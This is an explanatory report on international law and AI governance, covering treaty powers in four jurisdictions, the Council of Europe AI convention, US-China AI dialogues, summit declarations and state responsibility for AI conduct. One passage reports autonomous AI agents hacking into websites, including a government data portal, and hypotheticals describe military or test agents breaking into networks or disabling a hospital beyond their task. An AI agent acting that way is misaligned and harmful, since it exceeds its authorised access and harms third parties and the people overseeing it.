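A treaty does not change British law until Parliament legislates, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2017 in the *Miller* case on leaving the European Union. Ministers can instruct the AI Security Institute and the armed forces to follow a treaty, but they cannot order a private laboratory to open its models unless a statute gives them that power. They have more power to make Scotland comply than the American president had with Texas, because the Scotland Act 1998 lets the British government direct Scottish ministers to take action that an international obligation requires, or to stop action that would breach it.

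### What the European Commission can sign alone

The European Union is not a state, but it has legal personality and can make treaties. The European Commission, its executive, usually negotiates them. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, authorises a treaty's negotiation, signature and conclusion. The European Parliament must also consent to many treaties, including those in fields where it legislates on an equal footing with the Council. The two adopted the EU's AI Act this way, so a treaty on the same matters would probably need Parliament's consent.

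The Commission has twice tried to act without the Council's approval in cases that bear closely on AI. In September 1991 it signed a competition law agreement with the United States, under which the two sides would notify each other of cases and exchange information. France challenged the Commission's power to sign it. The Commission replied that the agreement was administrative, and that it could make such agreements because it already enforced competition law inside the European Community, the Union's predecessor.

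The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both arguments in *France v. Commission* (C-327/91) in 1994. Only the Community had legal personality, so the agreement bound the Community as a whole, which could be liable if the Commission failed to perform it. The Commission's power to enforce competition law within the Community did not allow it to conclude treaties on the subject, and past practice could not change how the founding treaty divided these powers. The Court annulled the Commission's act of concluding the agreement. The Council and the Commission jointly approved the agreement in 1995.

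*Council v. Commission* (C-660/13) concerned a non-binding addendum to a 2006 memorandum in which Switzerland had promised to contribute money towards reducing economic disparities in the enlarged Union. The Commission negotiated the addendum after Croatia joined in 2013 and, relying on its role as the Union's external representative, signed it without first asking the Council to approve the result. In 2016 the Court annulled the Commission's decision to sign. It held that judging whether the outcome still served the Union's interests was policy-making, which the EU treaties assign to the Council, and that the Council's earlier approval of the negotiations was not enough. The Court kept the effects of the signature in place until a new decision could replace the old one.

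The Commission's AI Office supervises the most capable models under the AI Act and takes part in the international network of AI institutes. It is part of the Commission and has no legal personality, so the Union would have to be the party to any binding agreement the Office signed with the other institutes, and the Council would have to approve it. The Office could not avoid this by relying on its powers over model developers, since the Commission tried the same argument about competition law and failed.

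The Office has more freedom with non-binding texts, but how much is uncertain. It can very probably take part in joint tests, compare methods and attend meetings without asking the Council each time, because this is ordinary administration. Setting a common threshold for dangerous capabilities in a network statement, or promising there to treat models from certain countries differently, would look more like policy. The Commission could argue that the Council had already made the policy when it adopted the AI Act. That argument is reasonable if the statement only applies the Act's existing standards, but weak if it adds new ones. The Swiss case shows that a mandate to negotiate does not automatically cover the text that results.

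The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have concluded arrangements guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. If such an arrangement were binding, the question of who may conclude it for the Union would arise again.

A treaty concluded by the Union binds the EU institutions and the member states under Article 216, and the Commission can take a member state that ignores it to court. In 2004 the Court of Justice held that France had failed in its duties under Mediterranean environmental agreements to which the Community was a party, because it had done too little about a hydroelectric power station's pollution of a lagoon, the Étang de Berre. But national security remains the responsibility of each member state, so an AI treaty meant to cover the French army's models would need France itself as a party.

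### The four systems compared

The table covers binding agreements.

| | Who signs | Who must approve | What becomes public | Must other bodies comply at home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president or an authorised official, including for an agency | The Senate for Article II treaties; other agreements need another legal basis, and agencies must consult the State Department | Most texts and their legal basis, within 120 days of entry into force | Federal agencies, on lawful orders; states and companies if the treaty is self-executing or a statute requires it |
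| China | A representative of the state, the government or a department | The State Council or the department; the Standing Committee for important treaties | Ratified treaties, in the Standing Committee's gazette; others under State Council rules | Departments and provinces, on the State Council's orders; Hong Kong only if Beijing extends the treaty |
| United Kingdom | A minister or an official with full powers | Ministers; the Commons can block ratification | Treaties, before ratification or after signature | Ministries and armed forces, on ministers' orders; companies only under a statute |
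| European Union | A person whom the Council has authorised, often from the Commission | The Council, and often the European Parliament | Treaties, in the Official Journal | EU institutions and member states, within the Union's powers |

The four differ more on non-binding texts. An American agency may have to report one to Congress after concluding it, while a British department usually has no legal duty to tell Parliament. The European Commission may need the Council's approval before signing one. China's 1990 law applies to treaties, agreements and other documents of the same nature, so it seems not to cover purely political texts.

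The last column matters, for example, for a duty to notify other governments of a dangerous capability within 48 hours, because a government can perform this duty only if the laboratory tells it in time. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, although a dangerous test result is not necessarily an incident. Chinese regulators have broad powers to demand information from companies that offer generative AI to the public. British ministers would probably need a new statute to require such reports from every laboratory.

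An American president may find the power in an existing statute, but a later president can stop using it. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to require reports from developers of the largest models. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If the United States had promised those reports to other states in a treaty, the revocation would have ended the developers' duty to report under the order, but the United States would still have been bound by the treaty.

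## Which state bodies do today's AI commitments reach?

Only one broad treaty is devoted to AI, and it excludes national defence. Nearly all other international agreements on frontier AI are political commitments, so a state body that ignores these commitments breaks no international law. Their wording still matters because it shows which state bodies governments expect to act, and negotiators may reuse it in a binding agreement.

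### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and the European Union signed that day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. Only states and the European Union can become parties, so a minister who signs does so for the whole state, not just her own ministry. Eleven non-member states helped to negotiate the text. Five of them were Latin American, and none came from Africa or continental East Asia, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

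This convention binds only states that ratify it, and it enters into force about three months after five signatories have done so, including at least three Council of Europe members. The Council's treaty office keeps the list of ratifications, which a lawyer would need to check for the date of the conduct in question. Before ratifying, a signatory has only a general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, which it can end by making clear that it will not join. The United States looks unlikely to ratify. The Biden administration signed, but Donald Trump has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his term for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

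Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to what its public authorities do with AI systems. According to the official explanatory report, "public authorities" include regional and municipal bodies and independent public entities. The convention therefore covers an AI institute with its own legal personality and a city that uses a model to allocate housing. It also covers private actors that work on a public authority's behalf, such as a company that screens benefit claims for a welfare ministry.

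The duty is looser for companies acting on their own behalf, including a laboratory that trains a frontier model with its own money. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from these companies' activities but can choose how. It must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration later. Each party owes the others some response to the risks from its laboratories, but the others would find it hard to prove that a particular response was inadequate.

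The convention also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore mostly excludes models that a laboratory is still training. That is a large gap for frontier AI, because dangerous capabilities often first appear during training or testing. The convention might still apply when a test affects outsiders. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If a test could give an agent access to people's private records, the developer's government would struggle to argue that the test could not interfere with those people's rights.

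Article 3 treats national security and defence differently. A party may apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests but is "not required" to, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. "Matters relating to national defence" fall outside the convention without any such condition. That wording comes almost unchanged from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which kept defence out of the organisation's work. The negotiators would therefore have had great difficulty writing a treaty covering armed forces there, even if they had wanted one.

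Neither exemption lists any bodies. An intelligence agency is a public authority, and a party can exempt the agency's surveillance models because of what they are for. The party would have a weaker case for exempting a model the agency uses to sort applications for clerical jobs. Ordinary police work also stays within the convention unless national security is at stake. The national security exemption can also cover private companies because, under the explanatory report, it applies whatever type of body carries out the activity. In the invented notification case, the defence ministry's training run would fall outside the convention as a defence matter, and probably also as research on an unreleased system, even though a private laboratory carried it out.

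Federal states can narrow their commitment further. A federal clause lets them reserve the right to take on obligations in line with their division of powers, as long as the convention applies to the central government. Where a province controls a subject, the federal government may then only have to inform the province of the relevant provisions and encourage it to act.

The convention contains no duty specific to general-purpose models. Its rules apply to any AI system with the potential to affect rights, from a frontier model to a small program that scores loan applications. National law does not usually supply such a duty either. Schwab and colleagues mapped rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. None of the twenty outside the European Union legally requires model developers to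 evaluate their models. A party that relied on existing domestic law as its "other appropriate measures" would often have few binding rules that cover frontier laboratories.

### Washington and Beijing publish different texts

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Each government published its own account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

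| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on "the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Responsible body | None | None |

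The sentences are otherwise so alike that officials probably negotiated them together and left each government to publish its own version. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the Chinese text keeps the older term. The difference is harmless while both governments mean the same technology, but many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could later argue that the channel was never meant for today's models.

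The difference in timing matters less. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese wording. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gives a third version, that the two teams had agreed on a meeting in the last quarter of the year.

Trump and Xi had the authority to make a binding agreement, but the published terms make it very unlikely that they did. The statements contain no date for opening the channel, no procedure for disputes and no definition of an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes these omissions in the American fact sheet. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote afterwards that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A tribunal would probably take this as further evidence that the United States did not intend to be legally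 bound.

Even if these sentences were binding, they would require little. The two states would have to maintain a channel, but not necessarily use it. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's network and the US government said nothing, China could complain of bad faith but could not cite a sentence that required a warning.

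### Who answers the telephone?

The commitment is in the name of the two countries. Neither text assigns it to a ministry, and nor does Xinhua's shorter Chinese account, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The agreement is almost certainly political, so the useful question is which officials the two leaders have put in charge.

So far the United States and China have chosen economic officials to lead their AI talks. 聯合新聞網 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads for the United States and Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also places the September exchanges in those consultations.

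This choice limits what the dialogue can deliver on its own. Bessent cannot order the Pentagon or an intelligence agency to disclose an incident. He Lifeng sits in the State Council, but the Chinese military answers to the Central Military Commission. Both men report to presidents who can give such orders, and a serious alert would presumably reach them, but an official who receives an urgent warning still needs to know whom to call.

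The arrangement also ties AI safety to trade. The two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips on 16 November and that two Chinese ministries objected. If the trade consultations broke down, the AI dialogue could lose the officials and meetings it depends on just when relations were worst. The link also has some merit, because the trade teams meet often and have the attention of both leaders.

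An investor quoted by The Straits Times thought the channel's value would depend on how the governments defined an incident and who staffed each end. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would probably need technical staff, perhaps from the existing AI institutes or new regulators. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders.

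Triolo also said that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan. Intelligence agencies and armed forces would hold much of the information about such incidents, and neither published text requires them to share it.

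### The November round

On 10 November Bessent said Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

The presidents met on 19 November. According to Chinese accounts, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, a policy position that assigns no task to any state body. The formal dialogue appears to have had a separate date. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article Caixin published on 24 November, carried a caption that still described the next dialogue as set for November, and 聯合新聞網 gave the date as 27 November. Both reports describe a plan rather than a result.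 An official account of that session would be the first place to look for a named contact point.

The unwritten understanding on military AI also dates from the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent told CNBC, an American business channel, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's statement was much less specific. Its foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

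The understanding between China and the United States to keep humans in charge of military AI is probably a political commitment. To rely on it as a legal one, either country would have to show that both had accepted the same definite duty, and the evidence so far comes mainly from remarks by the US treasury secretary on television. Neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Centrum.cz raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation in advance or would have to confirm each strike. The armed forces would have to carry out the commitment, but neither government has published an instruction to them.

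On the same day, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States reaffirmed in writing that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The declaration does not mention AI. The presidents could have repeated the agreement Joe Biden and Xi made in November 2024 that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. The omission does not withdraw that agreement, but repeating it in a trilateral text would have made it harder to deny later.

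The American and Chinese militaries also talk to each other directly. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group discussed unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Officials were still working on a memorandum on accident prevention, but progress was slow and there were disagreements inside the American administration. These talks include officers whom the AI dialogue does not reach, but the reported subjects are ships, aircraft and crises in general. If an AI-controlled drone strayed towards a Chinese vessel, the military channel, the AI channel or both might handle it, and the two governments have not explained which would come first.

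### Agreements between AI institutes

On 1 April 2024, Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum between their countries. Its aims are modest for a document signed at that level. The two governments announced that their AI institutes intended to carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and to explore staff exchanges. These aims do not appear to be legally binding, which is usual for a British memorandum.

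The two institutes are expected to carry out the memorandum. It assigns no tasks to the Pentagon or the British Ministry of Defence, and an intelligence agency that declined to help with a joint test would not have departed from it. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both have also changed some of their priorities. The new names did not in themselves end the cooperation, because both institutes are part of the departments whose ministers signed the memorandum.

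In September 2025 Trump and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed a wider memorandum called the Technology Prosperity Deal. It provides for the two countries' AI institutes to work together on measuring the capabilities of advanced models and to exchange staff. The memorandum was to take effect alongside progress on a separate trade deal, but American officials suspended work on it in December 2025 because of disagreements over trade. American memoranda with Japan and South Korea in October 2025 also provide for cooperation between institutes. A signatory's rank is therefore a poor guide to a commitment's reach, since a president who could bind the whole country signed a plan for cooperation between two technical offices.

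Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators cite AI partnerships that China concluded with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A partnership can be a treaty, a memorandum or a joint statement, so the number does not show how many of these countries have legal obligations to China, or which of their ministries would have to act.

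The main multilateral arrangement between institutes grew out of a statement of intent at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It began work in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The ten founding members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy supported the Seoul statement but did not join the network at its launch, while Kenya joined but had not been part of the statement.

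The network lists countries, but its founding mission statement was issued on behalf of their AI institutes and "government-mandated offices". Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. Their documents are non-binding, so the difference between the country and the office has no legal consequence. It matters in practice because a safety agency in one country may assume that membership gives it a channel to another country's whole government, when its counterpart there cannot speak for other ministries.

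Many of these bodies also cannot make anyone else act on what they find. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, governments had set up almost every evaluation body without power to act on its results. Such an institute could keep a promise to share a test result with its foreign partners, but it could not guarantee that a dangerous model would stay off the market, because that decision belongs to a regulator, a minister or the company.

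### Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration is a political text that directly addresses frontier AI. The countries "resolve" to support research on its risks and to develop policies based on those risks. The document has no signature block for ministers and ends with a list of the countries represented.

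The declaration does not exempt armies or intelligence services, and its commitments are made in the name of whole countries, so it could be read as covering them. But its policy passages concern civilian matters such as testing, transparency and public research, and they leave each government to choose which body will act. The text places the heaviest responsibility for safety on the companies and other organisations that build frontier models. A footnote extends "governments" and "countries" to include international organisations acting within their powers, which accommodates the European Union.

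At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to a further declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the Union also agreed to work on identifying the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, but no government promised to stop a model that crossed one. Identifying these thresholds is the most specific task in the summit series, and AI institutes do much of the technical work it requires. China did not join the ministers' statement.

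The Paris summit of February 2025 shifted its focus towards access, jobs and sustainability. About sixty countries and organisations supported its statement, including China and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to support it. The British government complained that the statement did not adequately address harder questions about national security. The criticism is fair, although the earlier declarations, which Britain had supported, had not assigned duties to security agencies either.

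Nearly ninety countries and organisations, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It has much wider support than the Bletchley declaration and is correspondingly looser, emphasising development and voluntary cooperation. It would therefore be hard to argue that a ministry that did nothing after the summit had broken its country's commitments under the declaration.

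In October 2023, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The G7's process covers only the most advanced systems, as Schwab and colleagues note, so its scope is close to frontier AI. But the code sets out voluntary testing and reporting for laboratories, and it contains few tasks for ministries.

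The UN General Assembly has kept its main work on AI civilian. Its March 2024 resolution on safe and trustworthy AI covers only systems in the "non-military domain". The scientific panel and annual dialogue that the Assembly created in August 2025 have the same limit. Such resolutions are recommendations, so excluding military systems does not release armies from any legal duty, but it keeps their conduct off the agenda of the forum where the most countries can ask about it.

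### The declaration addressed to armed forces

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. More than fifty states, including the United Kingdom, have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The State Department describes it as non-binding, and its measures are worded as what states "should" do.

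The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is unusually clear about who should act. Endorsing states should ensure that their military organisations adopt principles for responsible AI, and senior officials should oversee military systems whose failure could have grave consequences. Armed forces should train their personnel, test systems rigorously, and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A defence ministry can turn each of these measures into an order, whereas the civilian declarations give technology ministries no comparable measures.

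The declaration covers a wide range of military uses. The State Department's explanation includes weapons, systems that help commanders decide, and tools for recruitment, accounting and combining intelligence data. The declaration would therefore cover a frontier model that an army uses to summarise satellite reports, but it would cover the same model in a civilian intelligence agency only if the agency was supporting a military use. It does not require states to tell others about failures.

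The declaration's first version also asked states to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The revised version gained many endorsing states but dropped this measure. That makes the later understandings between American presidents and Xi more important, because they address human control over nuclear weapons and include China, a nuclear power that never endorsed the declaration.

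A separate series of summits on military AI, which began in The Hague at the same time, has lost the support of the largest military powers. At its meeting in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed a non-binding declaration, but the United States and China did not.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who agreed | Legally binding? | Bodies expected to act | Left out |
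|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | States and the European Union | Yes, once in force, for those that ratify | Public authorities and companies acting for them; the state must also address risks from other companies | Defence; national security if the state chooses; most research on unreleased systems |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | The two countries | Almost certainly not | None specified; economic officials lead in practice | No express exclusion |
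| US–China understanding on military AI, 2026 | The two presidents, orally | Probably not | Armed forces, by implication | Civilian uses |
| US–UK memorandum, 2024 | Two ministers | Almost certainly not | The two AI institutes | All other bodies |
| Technology Prosperity Deal, 2025 | The American president and British prime minister | Probably not | The AI institutes, for model testing | Defence and intelligence, for that testing |
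| International network | AI institutes and similar offices | No | Its members | All other bodies |
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | Countries and international organisations | No | Governments in general | Usually no express exclusion |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | General Assembly | No | UN bodies and participating states | The military domain |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Endorsing states | No | Military organisations and senior officials | Civilian intelligence agencies, mostly |

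Defence bodies are either outside these instruments or subject only to political promises. The convention, the only treaty among them, excludes defence bodies, and the text with the clearest instructions for them is not legally binding. Intelligence agencies are harder to place because none of the instruments names them. A government can exempt much of their work from the convention as national security, and the declaration on military AI usually doesn't cover a civilian agency. Such an agency could train or adapt a frontier model without coming under any legally binding AI-specific commitment in the table. The state's general obligations, such as those on human rights and the use of force, would still apply to what the agency did with the model.

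## Whose conduct can put the state in breach?

A state can breach an AI treaty through the conduct of people who had no part in signing it. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) set out whose conduct counts as the state's own. The Articles are not a treaty; the United Nations General Assembly only took note of them in December 2001, and the United Nations' *State responsibility* lists no convention based on them. But lawyers generally regard most of them as customary law, and the International Court of Justice has confirmed this for the rule on state organs.

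Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. When an army trains a very large model, the training is an act of the state, but the state is in breach only if it had promised not to train such a model, or to take some step first that it did not take.

The obligation also determines whether a breach requires harm or intention. A state that has promised to pass a law on licensing training runs by a certain date is in breach if it misses that date, even if no other state can show any damage. It is in breach even if nobody meant to break the promise, unless the obligation itself depends on intention.

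### Every branch and every level of government

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, including that of a village council or a junior clerk. The International Law Commission explains that this covers organs with separate legal personality, so a state AI institute with its own budget and legal status can still put the state in breach.

A state is also responsible for the conduct of its autonomous regions. In 1951 a Franco-Italian commission held that Italy was responsible for carrying out its peace treaty in Sicily, even though the region had issued the disputed decree. A French-Mexican commission had gone further in 1929, holding that a federal state is responsible for the conduct of its member states even if the constitution gives the central government no power to control them.

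The best-known modern example concerns the governor of Arizona. In 1982 the Arizona police arrested two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, over an attempted bank robbery in which the bank manager was murdered, and in 1984 a court sentenced both to death. The authorities never told them that they could contact the German consulate, which learned of the case from the brothers in 1992. Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999. Germany went to the International Court of Justice on 2 March, the day before Walter was due to be executed.

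The next day the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to ensure that Arizona did not execute Walter LaGrand before the case ended. According to the United Nations' *ICJ Calls on United States to Take Measures to Prevent Execution* (1999), the Court reasoned that the acts of any competent authority can make a state responsible, so the governor had to comply with the country's international undertakings. Arizona executed LaGrand that day.

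In *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001), the International Court of Justice found by thirteen votes to two that the United States had breached its order to do everything it could to delay an execution in Arizona. Several authorities contributed to the failure. The federal government sent the order to the governor without comment, which, the United Nations reported, the Court called "certainly less than could have been done". The Solicitor General, who represents the government before the US Supreme Court, told that court that such orders were not binding. The governor let the execution proceed although Arizona's clemency board had recommended a delay, and the US Supreme Court rejected Germany's request for one. The International Court of Justice did not need to divide the blame among these authorities, because only the United States was before it.

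A court could also put a state in breach of an AI treaty, for instance by forbidding an institute to send its test results abroad. A legislature could do so by repealing the law that requires laboratories to report.

### Armed forces, intelligence services and party bodies

Armed forces are the clearest case. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a party to an armed conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, including acts that violate orders.

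A state remains responsible for its army's conduct when the army leaves a task to software. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that legal writers often analyse autonomous cyber weapons under Article 8, which covers private groups and requires proof of state control. They argue that Article 4 is the right rule when a military cyber command deploys the system. This seems correct. If a military AI agent ordered to map a foreign network goes on to disable a hospital, the state cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that no officer chose the target, because one of its organs was operating the agent as equipment.

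Intelligence services are state organs too, even when their work is secret. In July 1985, agents of France's foreign intelligence service sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. France at first denied involvement, but admitted responsibility in September and later paid New Zealand compensation. A national security exemption in an AI treaty would limit what the state had promised, but the intelligence service would still be part of the state.

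China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, exists both as a Communist Party body and, under the constitution, as a state body. The two commissions have the same members in practice. China could not avoid responsibility for an order to train a prohibited military model by arguing that the members had issued it as the party's commission.

Other party bodies also have public functions. The office of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission is the same organisation as the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates generative AI. When it orders a company to withdraw a model, it acts for the state. The party's Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, has no equivalent state title. But the International Law Commission considers a body's actual powers and national practice as well as its legal label, so a party commission that decides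 how ministries allocate computing power could well count as a state organ.

International courts have said little about ruling parties, though a case about Iran offers some support for this reasoning. Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue. Although the constitution that made him Supreme Leader was not yet in force, the International Court of Justice counted him among the "organs of the Iranian State" whose approval had made the occupation Iran's own act.

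In practice, another state would seldom have to prove that a Chinese party commission was a state organ, because a ministry normally carries out the commission's decisions and the ministry's conduct is attributable to China. Some party activity isn't state conduct. For example, a party branch that runs study sessions for staff inside a private laboratory exercises no public power. It would be different if a ministry used the branch to pass on an order to hide test results.

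### Exceeding orders and borrowing public powers

Officials can put a state in breach even when they disobey it. Under Article 7, the conduct of an organ is attributable to the state if the organ acts in its official capacity, even if it exceeds its authority or ignores instructions. In the leading example, the *Caire* case of 1929, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to the local barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the men had acted under cover of their rank and used means the army had given them.

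A state is not responsible for its officials' purely private acts. In another Mexican case, an official injured a foreign claimant's interests twice, and the commission attributed to the state only the act he had committed in his official capacity. An army engineer who defies orders and uses a military computing cluster to train a model above a treaty limit would probably put the state in breach. She would not do so if she trained the model at home for her own business, using computing power she had rented.

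Article 5 also attributes to the state the conduct of outside bodies when they exercise governmental authority under national law. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. An arrest by the company's guards is an act of the state, but a ticket sale is not. Similarly, if a statute let a private testing company block the release of dangerous models, its decision to block or approve a model would be an act of the state, while its own research would remain private.

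The category is narrow. A government that licenses a laboratory to train models does not give the laboratory public authority over anyone else. A contract to test models for a ministry isn't enough either if the company only reports its findings and the ministry decides what to do with them.

Article 6 covers cases where one state lends an organ to another, which could include staff exchanges between AI institutes. The borrowing state is responsible only if the organ exercises the borrowing state's governmental authority under its exclusive direction. British testers who visit an American institute but still take instructions from London would not meet this condition. If the two institutes run a test on joint instructions and their AI agent breaks into a third country's network, the conduct may be attributable to both states.

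### How much control over a private group is enough?

Private conduct is generally not attributable to the state. Article 8 makes an exception for people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that caused the breach. International judges have disagreed about how much control a state must have.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, trained and armed them. Nicaragua argued that this made the United States responsible for everything the contras did.

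The Court applied two tests. Under the complete dependence test, a group counts as a state organ if it depends on the state so heavily that it is merely the state's instrument. All its official conduct is then attributable to the state. American help had been crucial to the contras, but the evidence did not show complete dependence. Under the effective control test, a state is responsible for a particular operation if it controlled it. The Court found that even general control over a highly dependent force did not prove that the United States had directed the contras' abuses. It held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras and for certain operations in which it had taken part.

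The Appeals Chamber of the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in *Tadić* (1999). It had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was an international conflict, which depended on the Bosnian Serb forces' link to Belgrade. It required only overall control, meaning that a state finances and equips an armed group and also helps to plan and supervise its operations. The state does not have to control each operation. The judges limited this test to organised groups with a military structure, and still required specific instructions from the state for the acts of individuals.

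The International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). The Court thought the test would stretch the link between a state and the conduct it is responsible for almost to breaking point. The case concerned the genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys. Belgrade had paid and supplied those forces, but their leaders had some real autonomy and had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, so they were not completely dependent on it. There was also no proof that Belgrade had instructed or directed the killings.

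Antonio Cassese, one of the judges in *Tadić*, argued that the Court's approach lets a state run an armed group from a distance and avoid responsibility by leaving the details to others. That is a serious weakness, particularly when the state can also hide its instructions. The case for effective control is that a state should answer only for conduct it brought about. Under overall control, a ministry that helps plan a laboratory's research programme might be responsible for things it never knew the laboratory was doing. In a dispute between states, a court today would most probably apply effective control.

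### Three laboratories

Suppose a treaty limits the size of training runs, and a laboratory exceeds the limit. The table shows whether each test would make the run an act of the laboratory's home state. It includes the overall control test only for comparison, since that test is for armed groups and a laboratory is not one.

| Laboratory | Complete dependence | Effective control | Overall control |
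|---|---|---|---|
| Private, with its own money | No | Only if officials direct this run | Almost certainly not |
| Private, with a defence contract | Almost never | Yes, if officials specify or direct this run | Perhaps, if officials help plan and supervise its work |
| State-owned | Rarely | Yes, if the state uses its ownership to bring about this run | Quite possibly |

Governments influence private laboratories through subsidies, export licences and safety rules, but none of these amounts to control over a particular training run. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to cooperate with intelligence work, and some critics of China argue that this makes its private companies in effect state bodies. The law does make it easier for an agency to give an order that a company will obey, but under Article 8 a claimant has to show that the agency gave one, and the power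 to give an order is only weak evidence that it did.

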